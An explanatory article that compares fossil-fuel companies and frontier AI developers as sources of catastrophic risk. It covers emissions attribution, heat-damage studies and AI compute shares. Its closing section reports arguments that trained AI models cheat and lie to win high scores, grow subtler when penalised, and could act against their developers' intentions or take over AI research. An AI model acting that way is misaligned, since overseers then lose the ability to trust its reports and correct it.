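# Corporate responsibility for existential risk: fossil-fuel companies and frontier AI developers

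## What is the claim that a few companies produce catastrophic risk?

Corporate responsibility for existential risk concerns what companies owe to everyone else when their business could help cause a worldwide catastrophe. Discussions often focus on two industries. Fossil-fuel companies extract the coal, oil and gas that warm the climate when people burn them. Developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are building systems that some of their own chief executives have publicly linked to human extinction. Studies of such dangers usually examine each threat separately, including nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change and AI. Luke Kemp, a researcher at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, instead groups the threats by who produces them, and argues that a handful of powerful organisations produce the worst ones. If Kemp is right, it might make sense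 to blame, sue and regulate oil companies and AI laboratories as members of one class.

### Terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, divides existential risks into extinction risks, such as a virus that kills everyone, and "stagnation risks", which people survive in a state of lasting deprivation. A collapse that kept humanity permanently at Stone Age living standards would be an example of stagnation.

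A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover. One example is the risk of a nuclear war that ruins several years of harvests and kills a billion people but leaves the survivors able to rebuild. Every existential risk is also a global catastrophic risk, but the reverse is not true.

The difference matters most for climate change. Torres calls it a "context risk", whose main effect is to make other dangers worse, for instance by setting states against each other. Kemp (2023), in a chapter on ecological crisis, says that it is not sensible to ask whether climate change is an existential threat, and that existing definitions of "existential" are of little use for assessing catastrophes. Kemp therefore uses the wider term, catastrophic risk, in his charge against companies. A fair test of the charge should use it too, since the survival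 of some people would not absolve an oil company.

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI is one, but a bank that uses OpenAI's model to answer customers' letters is not. A carbon major is one of the largest producers of oil, gas, coal or cement, as listed in the Carbon Majors database. ExxonMobil is one, but an airline is not, although it burns a lot of fuel. Both definitions include producers and exclude users, so adopting them already favours Kemp's view slightly.

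"Responsibility" has at least four senses. Suppose a company sells a medicine that passes every test known at the time but later turns out to harm patients' children. The company has causal responsibility because it helped bring about the harm, but few people would blame it. If it had seen the harm in its own trials and kept quiet, it would also have moral responsibility, meaning that it would deserve blame, even if the law allowed its silence. Legal responsibility means being answerable for the harm in law, and it can fall on a company that did nothing wrong. Some legal systems make a manufacturer pay for certain harms without any proof of carelessness, a rule called strict liability. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to prevent or repair harm, and it need not rest on past fault. The medicine's maker may have to run the recall simply because no one else knows which pharmacies received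 the medicine.

### Kemp's argument

Kemp made the case in "Agents of Doom", a 2021 essay for BBC Future, and returned to it in *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of societal collapse from the earliest settlements to the present. The Cambridge centre, CSER, gives the essay's thesis in a line: nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies all have the same source, "secretive, unchecked, power". Kemp does not number the steps, but the argument has roughly this shape:

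1. A small number of organisations produce the main catastrophic dangers.
2. These organisations gain profit, power or status from the activity that creates the danger, while the danger itself falls on everyone.
3. They hide the danger, or hide how much they know about it.
4. They use their wealth and influence to resist restraint.
5. So the danger comes from these organisations and the power they hold, and not from humanity in general, and reducing it means bringing them under control.

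In an August 2025 Guardian interview, Kemp described "agents of doom" as "large, psychopathic corporations and groups which produce global catastrophic risk". He named the military-industrial complex (armed forces and the firms that supply them), big tech and the fossil-fuel industry. *History is best told as a story of organized crime* (Parr, 2025) reprints most of the interview. In the book's epilogue, which the blog post *A History of Societal Collapse* (2025) reproduces at length, Kemp gives a narrower list when he urges readers not to work for an AGI lab, a fossil-fuel company or an arms manufacturer. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks.

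The narrower list is more useful. "Big tech" includes many businesses that nobody suspects of threatening human survival, and much of Kemp's complaint about it concerns surveillance. Arms makers fit the argument reasonably well, but governments buy the most dangerous weapons and decide whether to fire them, so a discussion of arms soon turns to states. In oil and AI, by contrast, private companies and some state-owned oil producers make most of the decisions themselves.

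Concentrated responsibility is easiest to see with nuclear weapons. On the podcast The Great Simplification in 2025, Kemp pointed out that one person, the president, decides whether the United States launches them. Fossil fuels are a harder case because billions of people burn them, as the podcast's host, Nate Hagens, objected. Kemp answered that using electricity contributes only indirectly and is nearly impossible to avoid, unlike a career at Shell. His reply addresses the responsibility of individual users better than it addresses the measurement problem behind the objection, which is how much of the warming to assign to the company that sold the fuel.

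The case that companies concealed risks is much stronger for the oil industry than for AI developers. Kemp's main example is Exxon, which did its own climate modelling and, in Kemp's account, decided in the 1980s to hide it. He also says the chemical makers 3M and DuPont knew in the 1970s that their PFAS compounds (long-lasting chemicals used in many consumer goods) could cause cancer and birth defects. Historians and courts can check these claims because they concern what particular people wrote and read in particular years.

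With AI, much of the evidence counts against the third premise. Kemp (2025) remarks in *Goliath's Curse* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a 2023 public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which he finds strange. A chief executive who signs a public warning is not hiding the danger in the way that Exxon is accused of hiding it, though AI developers might still conceal other things, such as the results of their internal tests. On the podcast, Kemp in effect accused them of something different, which is naming the danger and going ahead anyway. He cited Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as putting the likelihood of catastrophe at 25 per cent while continuing to build. People disagree about whether that is worse than concealment, but it is a different kind of wrong. An argument that covers both industries therefore has to rest on knowledge of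 the danger, which they could share, and leave secrecy to be established case by case.

Kemp's evidence that companies resist restraint is again mostly about oil. He notes that fossil-fuel companies compete for market share but regularly lobby together against climate action, and he accuses Shell, BP and others of spreading doubt about the science. For AI, he cites surveys in which most people do not want companies to try to build AGI. If sound, these surveys show that development continues without public consent, but they provide little evidence that developers have fought off regulation.

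### Why would anyone run such a company?

Nobody at ExxonMobil wants to wreck the climate for its own sake, so Kemp needs to explain why organisations would behave as the premises describe. He uses the term "Goliath" for a society made up of hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control energy and labour. He argues that Goliaths fall into "Goliath traps", races for resources, weapons or status in which each competitor acts in its own interest and all end up worse off.

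Kemp disputes the view, often held by economists, that such situations, known as tragedies of the commons or prisoner's dilemmas, are a general human problem. He told Hagens that in laboratory versions, ordinary people who can talk to each other mostly avoid the bad outcome. Those who fail to avoid it are more likely to have studied economics or finance, or to score high on the "dark triad" of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. Kemp then asked listeners to imagine ExxonMobil as a person, and suggested that this person would boast, hoard, distrust the neighbours and give away less than 1 per cent of their wealth.

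Kemp concedes that nobody can give a corporation a psychological test. The laboratory findings are about individuals, and applying them to companies would require evidence about how companies decide, which the thought experiment does not supply. Kemp's observation that supposed rivals cooperate when it benefits them is stronger. Besides the joint lobbying, his example is the Israeli firm NSO Group, which by his account sold its phone-hacking tool Pegasus, with official Israeli approval, to governments hostile to Israel. A firm caught in a pure arms race would not arm the other side. If such cooperation is typical, being trapped in a race is a weaker excuse than it sounds.

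The historical half of the argument concerns how concentrated power affects a society's judgement. Kemp drew on a database of roughly 440 states and a few dozen cases that he studied in depth. He divides risk into the hazard itself and a society's vulnerability, exposure and response to it. He argues that oligarchy worsens the response because the people who make the decisions are sheltered from the coming harm and have something to lose from change. Kemp also cites the archaeologist Peter Peregrine's finding that more inclusive societies came through past climatic shifts better than others. This evidence supports a claim about how societies cope with danger, but the ancient record can't settle whether modern companies create it. Hagens remarked during the interview that corporations had not been part of the original research on Goliaths.

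Reviewers have also criticised the book's history. In Advisor Perspectives (2026), William Bernstein, a writer on finance and economic history, calls the book provocative but at times overgeneralised, and complains that it omits the fall in extreme poverty from about 65 per cent of the world's people to roughly 10 per cent in half a century. Most of his objections do not affect the claim about a few dangerous organisations, but one bears on Kemp's proposal to put juries of randomly chosen citizens in charge of the most dangerous decisions. Kemp asks whether such a jury would have let Exxon bury its climate research or approved the first atomic test in 1945, when, he says, scientists could not rule out that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. He believes it would have done neither. Bernstein replies that the alternative to the bomb was an invasion of Japan that might have killed some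 five million people. A jury that heard this might well have approved the test. Kemp's Exxon example is more convincing, because it is hard to think of a comparable benefit to the public from hiding the research.

### Torres and the doomsday button

Five years before Kemp's essay, Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies existential risk, had also asked who might destroy the world, and reached a very different list of suspects. Torres complained that researchers studied dangerous technologies and neglected the people who might use them. Such a catastrophe needs an "agent-tool coupling", in which an agent is any entity that can choose its own actions and a tool is any technology that serves someone's ends. A peaceful world full of terrible weapons may be safer than a world of psychopaths with only one. Torres called the dangers that agents pose "agential risks", and the study of those agents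 "agential riskology".

The scheme divides agents by intention. Agents of terror would cause the catastrophe on purpose. To find them, Torres imagines a button that destroys the world and asks who would press it. Someone who wanted extinction would have to want everyone else dead and not mind dying too. This rules out most terrorists and nearly all states, because their aims require people to go on existing. The Irish Republican Army, for example, wanted to reclaim Northern Ireland, which it could not have done if humanity were extinct. Torres (2016), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, names five remaining candidates: apocalyptic believers, some ecoterrorists, people who want to kill as many others as possible before they die, negative utilitarians (who hold that the aim of morality is to minimise suffering, and might conclude that a world without people is best) and superintelligent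 machines.

Agents of error would do it by accident. Here Torres gives a calculation. Suppose 500 people have access to the button and each has a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one person presses it is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^500 ≈ 0.99,

or near certainty. The lesson Torres draws is about access: the more people can reach the button, the worse the odds.

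Kemp worries about the case where only a few agents have the means to cause a disaster. With five organisations at the same 1 per cent risk, the same formula gives a chance of disaster per decade of only about 5 per cent. For that chance to return to 99 per cent, each of the five would have to run a risk of about 60 per cent. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured such a risk for any company. With so few agents, the total risk depends almost entirely on how much risk each one takes, and Kemp's premises about profit, secrecy and resistance to restraint are reasons to think that each may take more than it should.

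A company that wants profit does not fit well into Torres's division between terror and error. It is not an agent of terror, for the same reason that North Korea is not, because ruin would defeat its purposes. Error fits somewhat better, and an AI developer that lost control of a system through a programming mistake would be a clear case. But Torres's examples of error are mishaps, such as faulty instruments and a virus that escapes from a laboratory. When an oil company sells oil and the customer burns it, the warming is a side effect of the product working as intended. An AI developer that proceeds with a project it believes carries a serious chance of catastrophe is taking a gamble rather than making a mistake. Criminal lawyers use the term "recklessness" for knowingly running an unjustified risk, and Torres's scheme has no separate category for it.

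The way *Agential Risks* classifies risks also tends to leave the companies out. Torres treats climate change as an accidental by-product of industrial civilisation, with no particular agent behind it. With AI, the agent is the superintelligent machine, and its programmers also count as agential risks if they make it hostile on purpose. There is no separate category for a well-meaning laboratory that builds the machine carelessly. This doesn't refute Torres, who set out to study a different group of people, but anyone who wants to hold companies responsible needs other criteria.

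### What a common class would require

Kemp's premises are a good start on those criteria, but he meant them to diagnose how the world goes wrong, and a class of companies used for blame, liability and regulation must be defined more precisely. Almost every company profits from what it does, so the premise about profit doesn't help define the class, and five conditions remain.

1. Each industry's activity poses a danger of global scale. This is Kemp's own starting point.

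2. A few organisations account for a large part of that danger. This too is Kemp's, though "a large part" needs a number or at least a method, and the method for tonnes of carbon dioxide may not carry over to a danger that has not yet materialised.

3. The companies know of the danger. Kemp implies this, because nobody can cover up what they have not noticed. But he runs knowledge together with concealment, and separating them is an addition to his argument, one that the public warnings of AI executives make necessary.

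4. The companies resist restraint or neglect safety. Resistance comes from Kemp. Neglect does not, at least not as a separate test, and it belongs in the condition because a company could welcome regulation in public and still spend next to nothing on making its product less dangerous.

5. The same remedies suit both industries. Kemp does propose shared remedies. Besides citizens' juries, he would ban the "revolving door" through which people move between regulators and the firms they regulate, and he would turn corporations into worker cooperatives with a legal duty to provide social and environmental benefits. For him these follow from the diagnosis. Treating a common remedy as a condition that the grouping must meet is a further step, and the reason for it is practical. Drunk drivers and surgeons who operate drunk both endanger lives and both know it, yet nobody proposes to govern roads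 and operating theatres with a single statute.

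## How much of climate change can be traced to particular companies?

In 2013, Richard Heede of the Climate Accountability Institute, a small American research group, released the first Carbon Majors database, which lists the emissions from each large producer's coal, oil, gas or cement. The British think tank InfluenceMap now hosts the database, and its latest release, *Carbon Majors 2024 Data Update*, came out in 2026 with figures for 2024. Many of the familiar claims that a certain number of companies caused a certain share of emissions are based on Heede's method.

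### From barrels to tonnes

Official statistics usually count emissions by country, but Heede counted them by company, starting from what each one extracted. Carbon Majors' *Methodology* describes the procedure as follows.

1. Find out how much the company produced in a year. The compilers prefer its own annual reports and regulatory filings, and fall back on sources such as the US Energy Information Administration when a company publishes poor figures or none. They look for net production, meaning the part that the company owns. A firm with 40 per cent of a joint venture gets 40 per cent of its oil. Crude that a company buys from others to refine or resell does not count, because it already appears under whoever pumped it.

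2. Deduct the part that nobody burns. Some oil becomes petrochemicals such as plastics, which lock the carbon away. The compilers use one deduction per fuel for every company. That may be about right for the world as a whole, but it overstates the emissions of a producer that sells mostly to chemical plants.

3. Multiply what is left by an emission factor, the amount of carbon dioxide (CO2) that a unit of the fuel gives off when it burns. A tonne of lignite, a low-grade coal, yields about 1.2 tonnes of CO2, and a tonne of anthracite about 2.6.

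4. Add the producer's own emissions. These come from flaring (burning off unwanted gas), from CO2 that gas-processing plants vent, from methane leaks and from gas that producers use to run their own operations. Each tonne of methane counts as 28 tonnes of CO2, in line with its warming effect over a century. For cement, the compilers count only the CO2 that limestone releases in the kiln, since the kiln's fuel is already in some coal or gas company's entry.

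5. Divide the company's CO2 by the world's total from fossil fuels and cement. Methane stays out of this last step.

Take a company that pumps one million barrels of oil a day. The factor for oil is 371.4 kg of CO2 per barrel, which already allows for non-energy uses:

1,000,000 barrels × 365 days = 365 million barrels a year

365 million barrels × 371.4 kg = 135.6 million tonnes of CO2

Flaring adds 15.94 kg of CO2 for every tonne from burning the oil, and venting adds 3.83 kg. Together they bring the company's CO2 emissions to 138.2 million tonnes. Leaked methane adds the equivalent of another 7.3 million tonnes, for a total of 145.5 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent. The world emitted about 38.6 billion tonnes of fossil CO2 in 2024, so the company's share of CO2 is 138.2 million ÷ 38.6 billion, or 0.36 per cent.

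About 93 per cent of this imaginary company's total comes from its customers' engines and boilers. Across the whole database the figure is nearly 90 per cent. An accountant could equally assign those tonnes to the airline or household that burned the fuel, and the chemistry gives no reason to prefer either choice. A later section discusses the separate question of whether the producer or the user deserves the blame.

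The known gaps mostly make the totals too low. Production records are patchy before 1933, when US law began to require full financial disclosure, and the compilers leave missing early years blank. A bigger problem for assigning blame is that each company's total includes all the past emissions of any firm it bought. ExxonMobil's includes the emissions of Exxon, Mobil and the parts of Standard Oil from which they descend.

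### Who is on the list

In 2024 the 166 active producers in the database accounted for 80 per cent of the world's CO2 from fossil fuels and cement, and 32 of them accounted for more than half of the world total. Reaching half took 38 companies five years earlier and, according to Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies*, 36 in 2023. Mergers explain some of the decline, but the biggest producers have also expanded. Almost two-thirds of the 32 raised their emissions in 2024, compared with 28 per cent of the companies in the bottom half of the ranking.

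The ten largest companies on InfluenceMap's list are all wholly or mainly state-owned. State-owned companies produced 53 to 54 per cent of the world's fossil and cement CO2 in 2024 (InfluenceMap prints both 53.4 and 54.0), while more than 90 investor-owned companies produced 23.7 per cent. A government or court with power over every investor-owned company on the list would therefore reach less than a quarter of these emissions.

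State companies account for a smaller share of historical emissions than of recent ones. The table, drawn from InfluenceMap, compares some producers' shares of CO2 in 2024 with their shares since the start of the Industrial Revolution.

| Producer | Owner | Share of 2024 CO2 | Share of CO2 since 1750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco | State | 4.28% | 3.66% |
| Coal India | State | 3.92% | 1.71% |
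| CHN Energy (China) | State | 3.91% | 1.23% |
| Gazprom | State | 2.76% | 2.33% |
| ExxonMobil | Investors | 1.58% | 2.79% |
| Chevron | Investors | 1.33% | 3.08% |
| Shell | Investors | 0.97% | 2.02% |
| BP | Investors | 0.80% | 2.13% |

Chevron ranks fourth in the historical list, behind the former Soviet Union, China's coal industry before 2005 and Saudi Aramco, but fifteenth for 2024. Over the whole period, 178 producers account for 70 per cent of fossil and cement CO2. Of these, 81 account for more than half of all such emissions, and 22 for more than a third. State-owned companies account for 31.0 per cent of the total, investor-owned companies for 24.1 per cent and "nation-state producers" for 14.8 per cent. The last category covers places such as the Soviet Union, where no separate company existed or left adequate records.

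Changes in how emissions are categorized make the rise of state-owned companies look more sudden than it was. Large amounts of carbon move from one category to another when Soviet output ends in 1991 and when Chinese coal output is assigned to individual companies after 2004. Carbon Majors divided the Chinese output this way, and made similar changes for Russia, Poland and three other countries, in its update with data for 2023. Counting state-owned companies and nation-states together avoids the problem, and by that measure state-controlled producers have emitted more than private ones since the 1950s.

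These numbers support the view that a small number of organisations supply most of the carbon, though there are 32 of them and they include arms of the Saudi, Chinese, Indian, Iranian and Russian states. They give less support to the view that a handful of Western corporations are mainly responsible for climate change. Emissions from ExxonMobil's entire output in 2024, including everything its customers burned, came to 1.58 per cent of the world total, only slightly more than the 1.3 per cent by which global fossil CO2 grew that year. Even so, most legal action has targeted Western oil companies, as Eco-Business' *Asian state-owned companies dominate global carbon emissions* notes.

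### The "100 companies" claim

The best-known version of these findings, that 100 companies cause 71 per cent of global emissions, comes from a 2017 report that Heede's institute produced with CDP, a charity that collects environmental data from companies. Snopes (2021) traced a viral post on the subject to a Guardian headline about the report. According to the post, as PolitiFact quotes it, 100 corporations would still produce 70 per cent of global emissions if everyone recycled, gave up plastic straws and drove an electric car.

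The report covered only industrial greenhouse gases emitted between 1988 and 2015, which left out sources such as deforestation and most farming. The share traced to companies depends on which total is used. The 34.7 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent that InfluenceMap traced to its 166 producers in 2024 was about two-thirds of that year's 53.2 billion tonnes of all greenhouse gases, compared with the 80 per cent figure for fossil and cement CO2.

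Not all of the 100 companies were corporations in the ordinary sense. CDP's announcement, *New report shows just 100 companies are source of over 70%* (2017), attributes 59 per cent of the historic emissions to state-owned producers and 32 per cent to publicly listed companies.

The post's worst mistake is about electric cars. Full Fact's *Are 100 companies causing 71% of carbon emissions?* (2018) explains that the figure includes what customers release when they use the fuel. If every driver switched to an electric car, oil companies would sell far less petrol, and the emissions attributed to them would fall. So the statistic can't show that consumers' choices make no difference. It is still worth collecting because it shows where a limit on extraction would have the most effect.

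### The world without Chevron

A company's share of emissions does not by itself establish its share of the harm. To sue over an injury, a person usually has to show that it would not have happened "but for" what the defendant did. Attribution studies use models to estimate how much of a harm would not have happened without a given source. *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (Callahan and Mankin, Nature, 2025) does this for the economic damage from extreme heat.

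Their method takes one company at a time out of history. For Chevron, the calculation is:

Chevron's damage = losses with everyone's emissions − losses with everyone's emissions except Chevron's

Callahan and Mankin linked emissions to economic losses in three steps. They first ran a simplified climate model, FaIR, with and without Chevron's CO2 and methane, using 1,001 settings to reflect uncertainty about how the climate responds. Without Chevron's emissions, the world was about 0.025 °C cooler in 2020, out of a little over 1 °C of warming. They then used 80 simulations from full-scale climate models to estimate how much the five hottest days of the year warm in each region for each degree of global warming. Finally, they applied a statistical relationship between the heat of those five days and economic growth, estimated from regional records for 1979 to 2016. In tropical regions, each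 extra degree on those days reduces that year's growth by more than one percentage point. In cool regions, the effect is small or even positive.

Suppose the hottest days in a tropical province warm by 1.4 °C for each degree of global warming. Chevron's 0.025 °C of global warming then makes those days 0.035 °C hotter. At one percentage point of growth lost per degree, this lowers the province's growth by 0.035 percentage points, or $35 million in an economy of $100 billion. The full calculation repeats this for every region and every year from 1991 to 2020, and allows for growth to recover in the two or three years after each hot year.

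Callahan and Mankin put the total loss from the emissions of 111 companies at $28 trillion, with a 90 per cent range of $12 trillion to $49 trillion. Investor-owned and state-owned companies each account for about half. Saudi Aramco's share is $2.05 trillion, Gazprom's about $2 trillion, Chevron's $1.98 trillion, ExxonMobil's $1.91 trillion and BP's $1.45 trillion. Chevron's figure could plausibly be anywhere from $0.79 trillion to $3.57 trillion, so the order of these five means little. But if the study's damage estimates are sound, it is implausible that any of the five caused no loss.

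The results are much less certain for a single disaster. Chevron's emissions account for an estimated $28.8 billion of losses from the 2012 heatwave in the United States, with a range of $4 billion to $61 billion. For the 2010 Russian heatwave, the central estimate is a loss of $2.8 billion, but the range extends to a gain of about $1 billion. A plaintiff therefore has stronger evidence for a claim about many hot years than for one about a particular summer.

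The answer also depends on when the counting starts. An emitter responsible for 5 per cent of all emissions since 1850 caused $4.2 trillion in heat losses. Counting only its emissions from 1977, when Exxon scientists made their first accurate projection of warming, reduces the figure to $3.3 trillion, and starting in 1990 reduces it to $2.5 trillion. The choice among these dates isn't a scientific one. A later date makes sense if blame requires knowledge, but there is no reason to leave out nineteenth-century emissions if only cause matters.

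One objection to the "but for" calculation is that if Chevron had never drilled, other companies would have sold some of the missing oil. Callahan and Mankin hold the rest of the economy fixed and say that their method does not distinguish between a Chevron that never produced the fuel and a Chevron that produced it but prevented or removed the emissions. The second reading is easier to defend, because if Chevron had sold the same oil, its rivals would have had no gap to fill. On that reading, though, the $1.98 trillion measures the harm done by Chevron's emissions, not how much better off the world would have been without the company.

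The other objection is that the study leaves out the enormous benefits of fossil fuels. Callahan and Mankin reply that the companies have already been paid for those benefits, and that making a useful medicine does not excuse a manufacturer from warning of its side effects. This reply works for the question of who should pay for the damage, especially since the worst losses fall on hot, poor countries that used little of the fuel. It doesn't settle whether the fuel did more harm than good, which the study does not address. The study's estimate of the damage is also incomplete because it excludes floods, storms and rising seas.

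### Heatwaves, one at a time

In a second Nature paper from the same year, *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025) studied heatwaves without estimating their economic damage. They started with 226 heatwaves from 2000 to 2023 in EM-DAT, an international disaster database, and dropped 13 that failed statistical checks or caused problems later in the analysis. For each of the remaining 213, they estimated how the odds and temperature of such an event change as the planet warms, then compared the actual climate with that of 1850–1900. Warming had made every one of them hotter and more likely. The median heatwave of 2000–2009 had become about 20 times more likely, and that of 2010–2019 about 200 times.

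The study then divided the warming among 180 producers, again by running a climate model with and without each one's emissions. Of about 1.30 °C of warming by 2023, the producers together account for 0.67 °C, and the 14 largest for 0.33 °C. The producers' share depends on which total is used. They emitted 75 per cent of the CO2 from fossil fuels and cement since 1850, but 57 per cent of all human CO2, which includes emissions from land clearance. They caused about 52 per cent of the warming when every other influence on the climate is also counted. All three figures are correct, so a campaigner or a company's lawyer can choose the one that best supports their case.

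The finding that attracted most attention is that individual producers' emissions made between 16 and 53 of the heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely. Carbon Brief's *Study links world's top oil and gas firms to 200 more intense* gives the example of Saudi Aramco, whose emissions had this effect on 51 heatwaves. Yet on average, they made the 213 heatwaves only 0.04 °C hotter. Elgaugol, a Russian coal company at the bottom of the list, produced about 0.01 per cent of historical emissions, but even that made 16 heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely.

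These ratios are large because the starting odds are close to zero. For example, a heatwave might have had a one-in-a-billion chance of happening in any year before industrialisation and have a one-in-50 chance now. A company whose emissions added a one-in-100,000 chance would have multiplied the original odds by about 10,000 but supplied only 0.05 per cent of today's risk. Quilcaille and colleagues conclude that small producers matter, which is true in the sense that thousands of small contributions add up. But the number of degrees a company added is a better guide to its individual contribution. For heatwaves in 2010–2019, the 14 largest producers together added a median of 0.47 °C and the other 166 together added 0.38 °C, out of a total of 1.68 °C.

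The heatwave study covers 226 reported heatwaves, but only nine were in Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean, largely because heatwaves there are less likely to be recorded. The study's calculation also omits aerosols, the fine particles that burning fuel releases. Aerosols offset about 10 per cent of the fossil-fuel sector's warming, although they also kill millions of people a year through air pollution.

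Neither study depends on the other's weakest step. Callahan and Mankin rely on a contestable link between heat and economic growth, while Quilcaille and colleagues estimate only temperatures and the odds of heatwaves. Both find that the largest producers have each warmed the world by a few hundredths of a degree, and that such a small change can have large effects when billions of people are exposed to it.

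### Is climate change an existential risk?

Trillions of dollars in lost income are a global harm, but far from human extinction. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, makes the strongest case for taking the worst outcomes seriously. Its lead author, Luke Kemp, also made the charge against "agents of doom" that opened this discussion.

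The paper gives four reasons for concern. Climate change has played a part in the collapse or transformation of many past societies and in all five great mass extinctions. It could set off other disasters, such as wars and epidemics. It could strain food, water and economies in many places at once, so that failures spread from one system to another. And it could leave humanity unable to recover from a separate disaster, such as a nuclear war. In the worst scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, temperatures in the next century reach levels last seen about 50 million years ago.

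Kemp and colleagues do not say that any of this is likely. They make a risk-management argument that researchers have concentrated on moderate warming, so nobody knows how bad the extremes would be. In a University of Cambridge press release, *Climate change* (2022), Kemp described the range of possible warming as having a "fat tail", meaning that extreme outcomes are unlikely, but not unlikely enough to ignore safely.

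Other researchers put the risk of extinction very low. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change over the next century at about 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 10 for AI. He examined the expected effects, including crop losses, rising seas and the spread of tropical disease, and concluded that none threatened extinction or a collapse from which humanity could never recover. People live in a wide range of climates, and large areas would remain habitable even if the tropics became unbearable.

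The two sides disagree less than it seems. Ord's review mainly concerns the direct effects of climate on people, for which the case for a low estimate is good. Kemp and colleagues worry most about what people would do to one another under pressure, and whether societies would recover. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate the probability of either, so Ord's figure, like any other, is an informed judgement.

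Under current projections, the most extreme warming scenarios look less likely than they did a decade ago. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report* of November 2025 projected about 2.8 °C of warming this century under existing policies, and 2.3 to 2.5 °C if countries kept all their pledges. In each case, warming has roughly a one-in-three chance of exceeding the projected level. But governments plan to produce more than twice as much fossil fuel in 2030 as would fit with a 1.5 °C limit, according to figures that InfluenceMap cites.

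Warming of nearly 3 °C would cause severe harm worldwide, which is enough to class climate change as a global catastrophic risk. The evidence that it could end humanity or permanently ruin humanity's prospects is much weaker and depends on indirect effects. Critics of oil companies who call the risk "existential" are therefore relying on the least certain part of the science, though the better-established harms are enough to support a serious charge.

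Existential risk is also hard to divide among companies the way attribution studies divide heat damage. Callahan and Mankin found that losses rise almost in a straight line with emissions, at about $834 billion for each percentage point of the world total, so a company with twice the emissions did about twice the damage. A collapse might instead depend on crossing a threshold. If warming passed the threshold by 0.1 °C, removing Chevron's 0.025 °C would not have prevented the collapse, and neither would removing any other single company's contribution. If warming passed it by only 0.01 °C, Chevron would be a "but for" cause of the entire catastrophe, and so would each of its large rivals. Because nobody knows where such a threshold lies, it makes more sense to estimate how much each company's emissions raise the chance of crossing it, which neither study does.

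## How much of the danger from AI can be assigned to particular developers?

AI has no counterpart to the Carbon Majors database. The nearest substitute is an estimate of how much computing power, or "compute", each developer uses to train its models and run them for customers. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates this for five of the largest frontier developers at the end of 2025. It expresses each total as the number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, that could do the same work.

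| Developer | Median estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI starts from the company's own disclosure of the electrical power its computing uses, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. The estimate for Anthropic depends heavily on a memo for investors in which OpenAI estimated its rival's capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Outsiders do not know how Google and Meta divide their chips between frontier AI and other work, such as choosing which advertisements to show.

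The five use less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. The median estimates for the five add up to 6.1 million, or 38 per cent of the chips in operation. AI compute is still far more concentrated than fossil fuels, where it takes 32 producers to reach half of CO2 emissions. The concentration may also increase. In an illustration that Epoch calls naive, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the world's compute, their compute grows a third faster than the total, and they hold about 80 per cent within five years.

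Compute is a poor guide to danger, though. OpenAI spent roughly half of its 2025 compute on serving customers, most of whom were doing nothing that could contribute to a catastrophe. Model capability would be a better guide, but a lead in capability does not last long. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that in October 2026 such models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. At that rate, a hacking ability that only a few companies' models have in January will be available as a download by August, and the developer that reached it first will be one of many sources.

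### From a model to a catastrophe

The most familiar route is misuse, in which someone who wants to cause a disaster, for instance by releasing an engineered virus, gets help from a model. The developer has contributed by building a model that can help and by failing to block the request. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints a reply to critics in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company's filters against biological misuse are so strict that biologists joke about them and competitors advertise their own looser ones. But filters can fail without anyone noticing. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters that it had previously missed, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

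The harm from AI misuse, like the harm from oil, occurs when customers use the product. But every litre of petrol burned warms the planet a little, while almost no conversation with a chatbot makes a pandemic more likely. A developer's sales are therefore a poor measure of the damage it might do.

Humans could lose control of AI without any customer acting maliciously. Paul Christiano helped to invent a standard method of training chatbots and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argues that training produces models that pursue high scores, that these models increasingly cheat and lie to get them, and that penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. If AI takes over AI research, there could soon be billions of agents that outperform the best people at almost everything but whose goals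 are not the ones their makers intended.

An AI developer could cause a catastrophe before it has sold anything. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, and rates a catastrophe from customers' use of them as unlikely compared with one from use inside the company. Counting products sold, as one counts barrels of oil, would miss this internal use.

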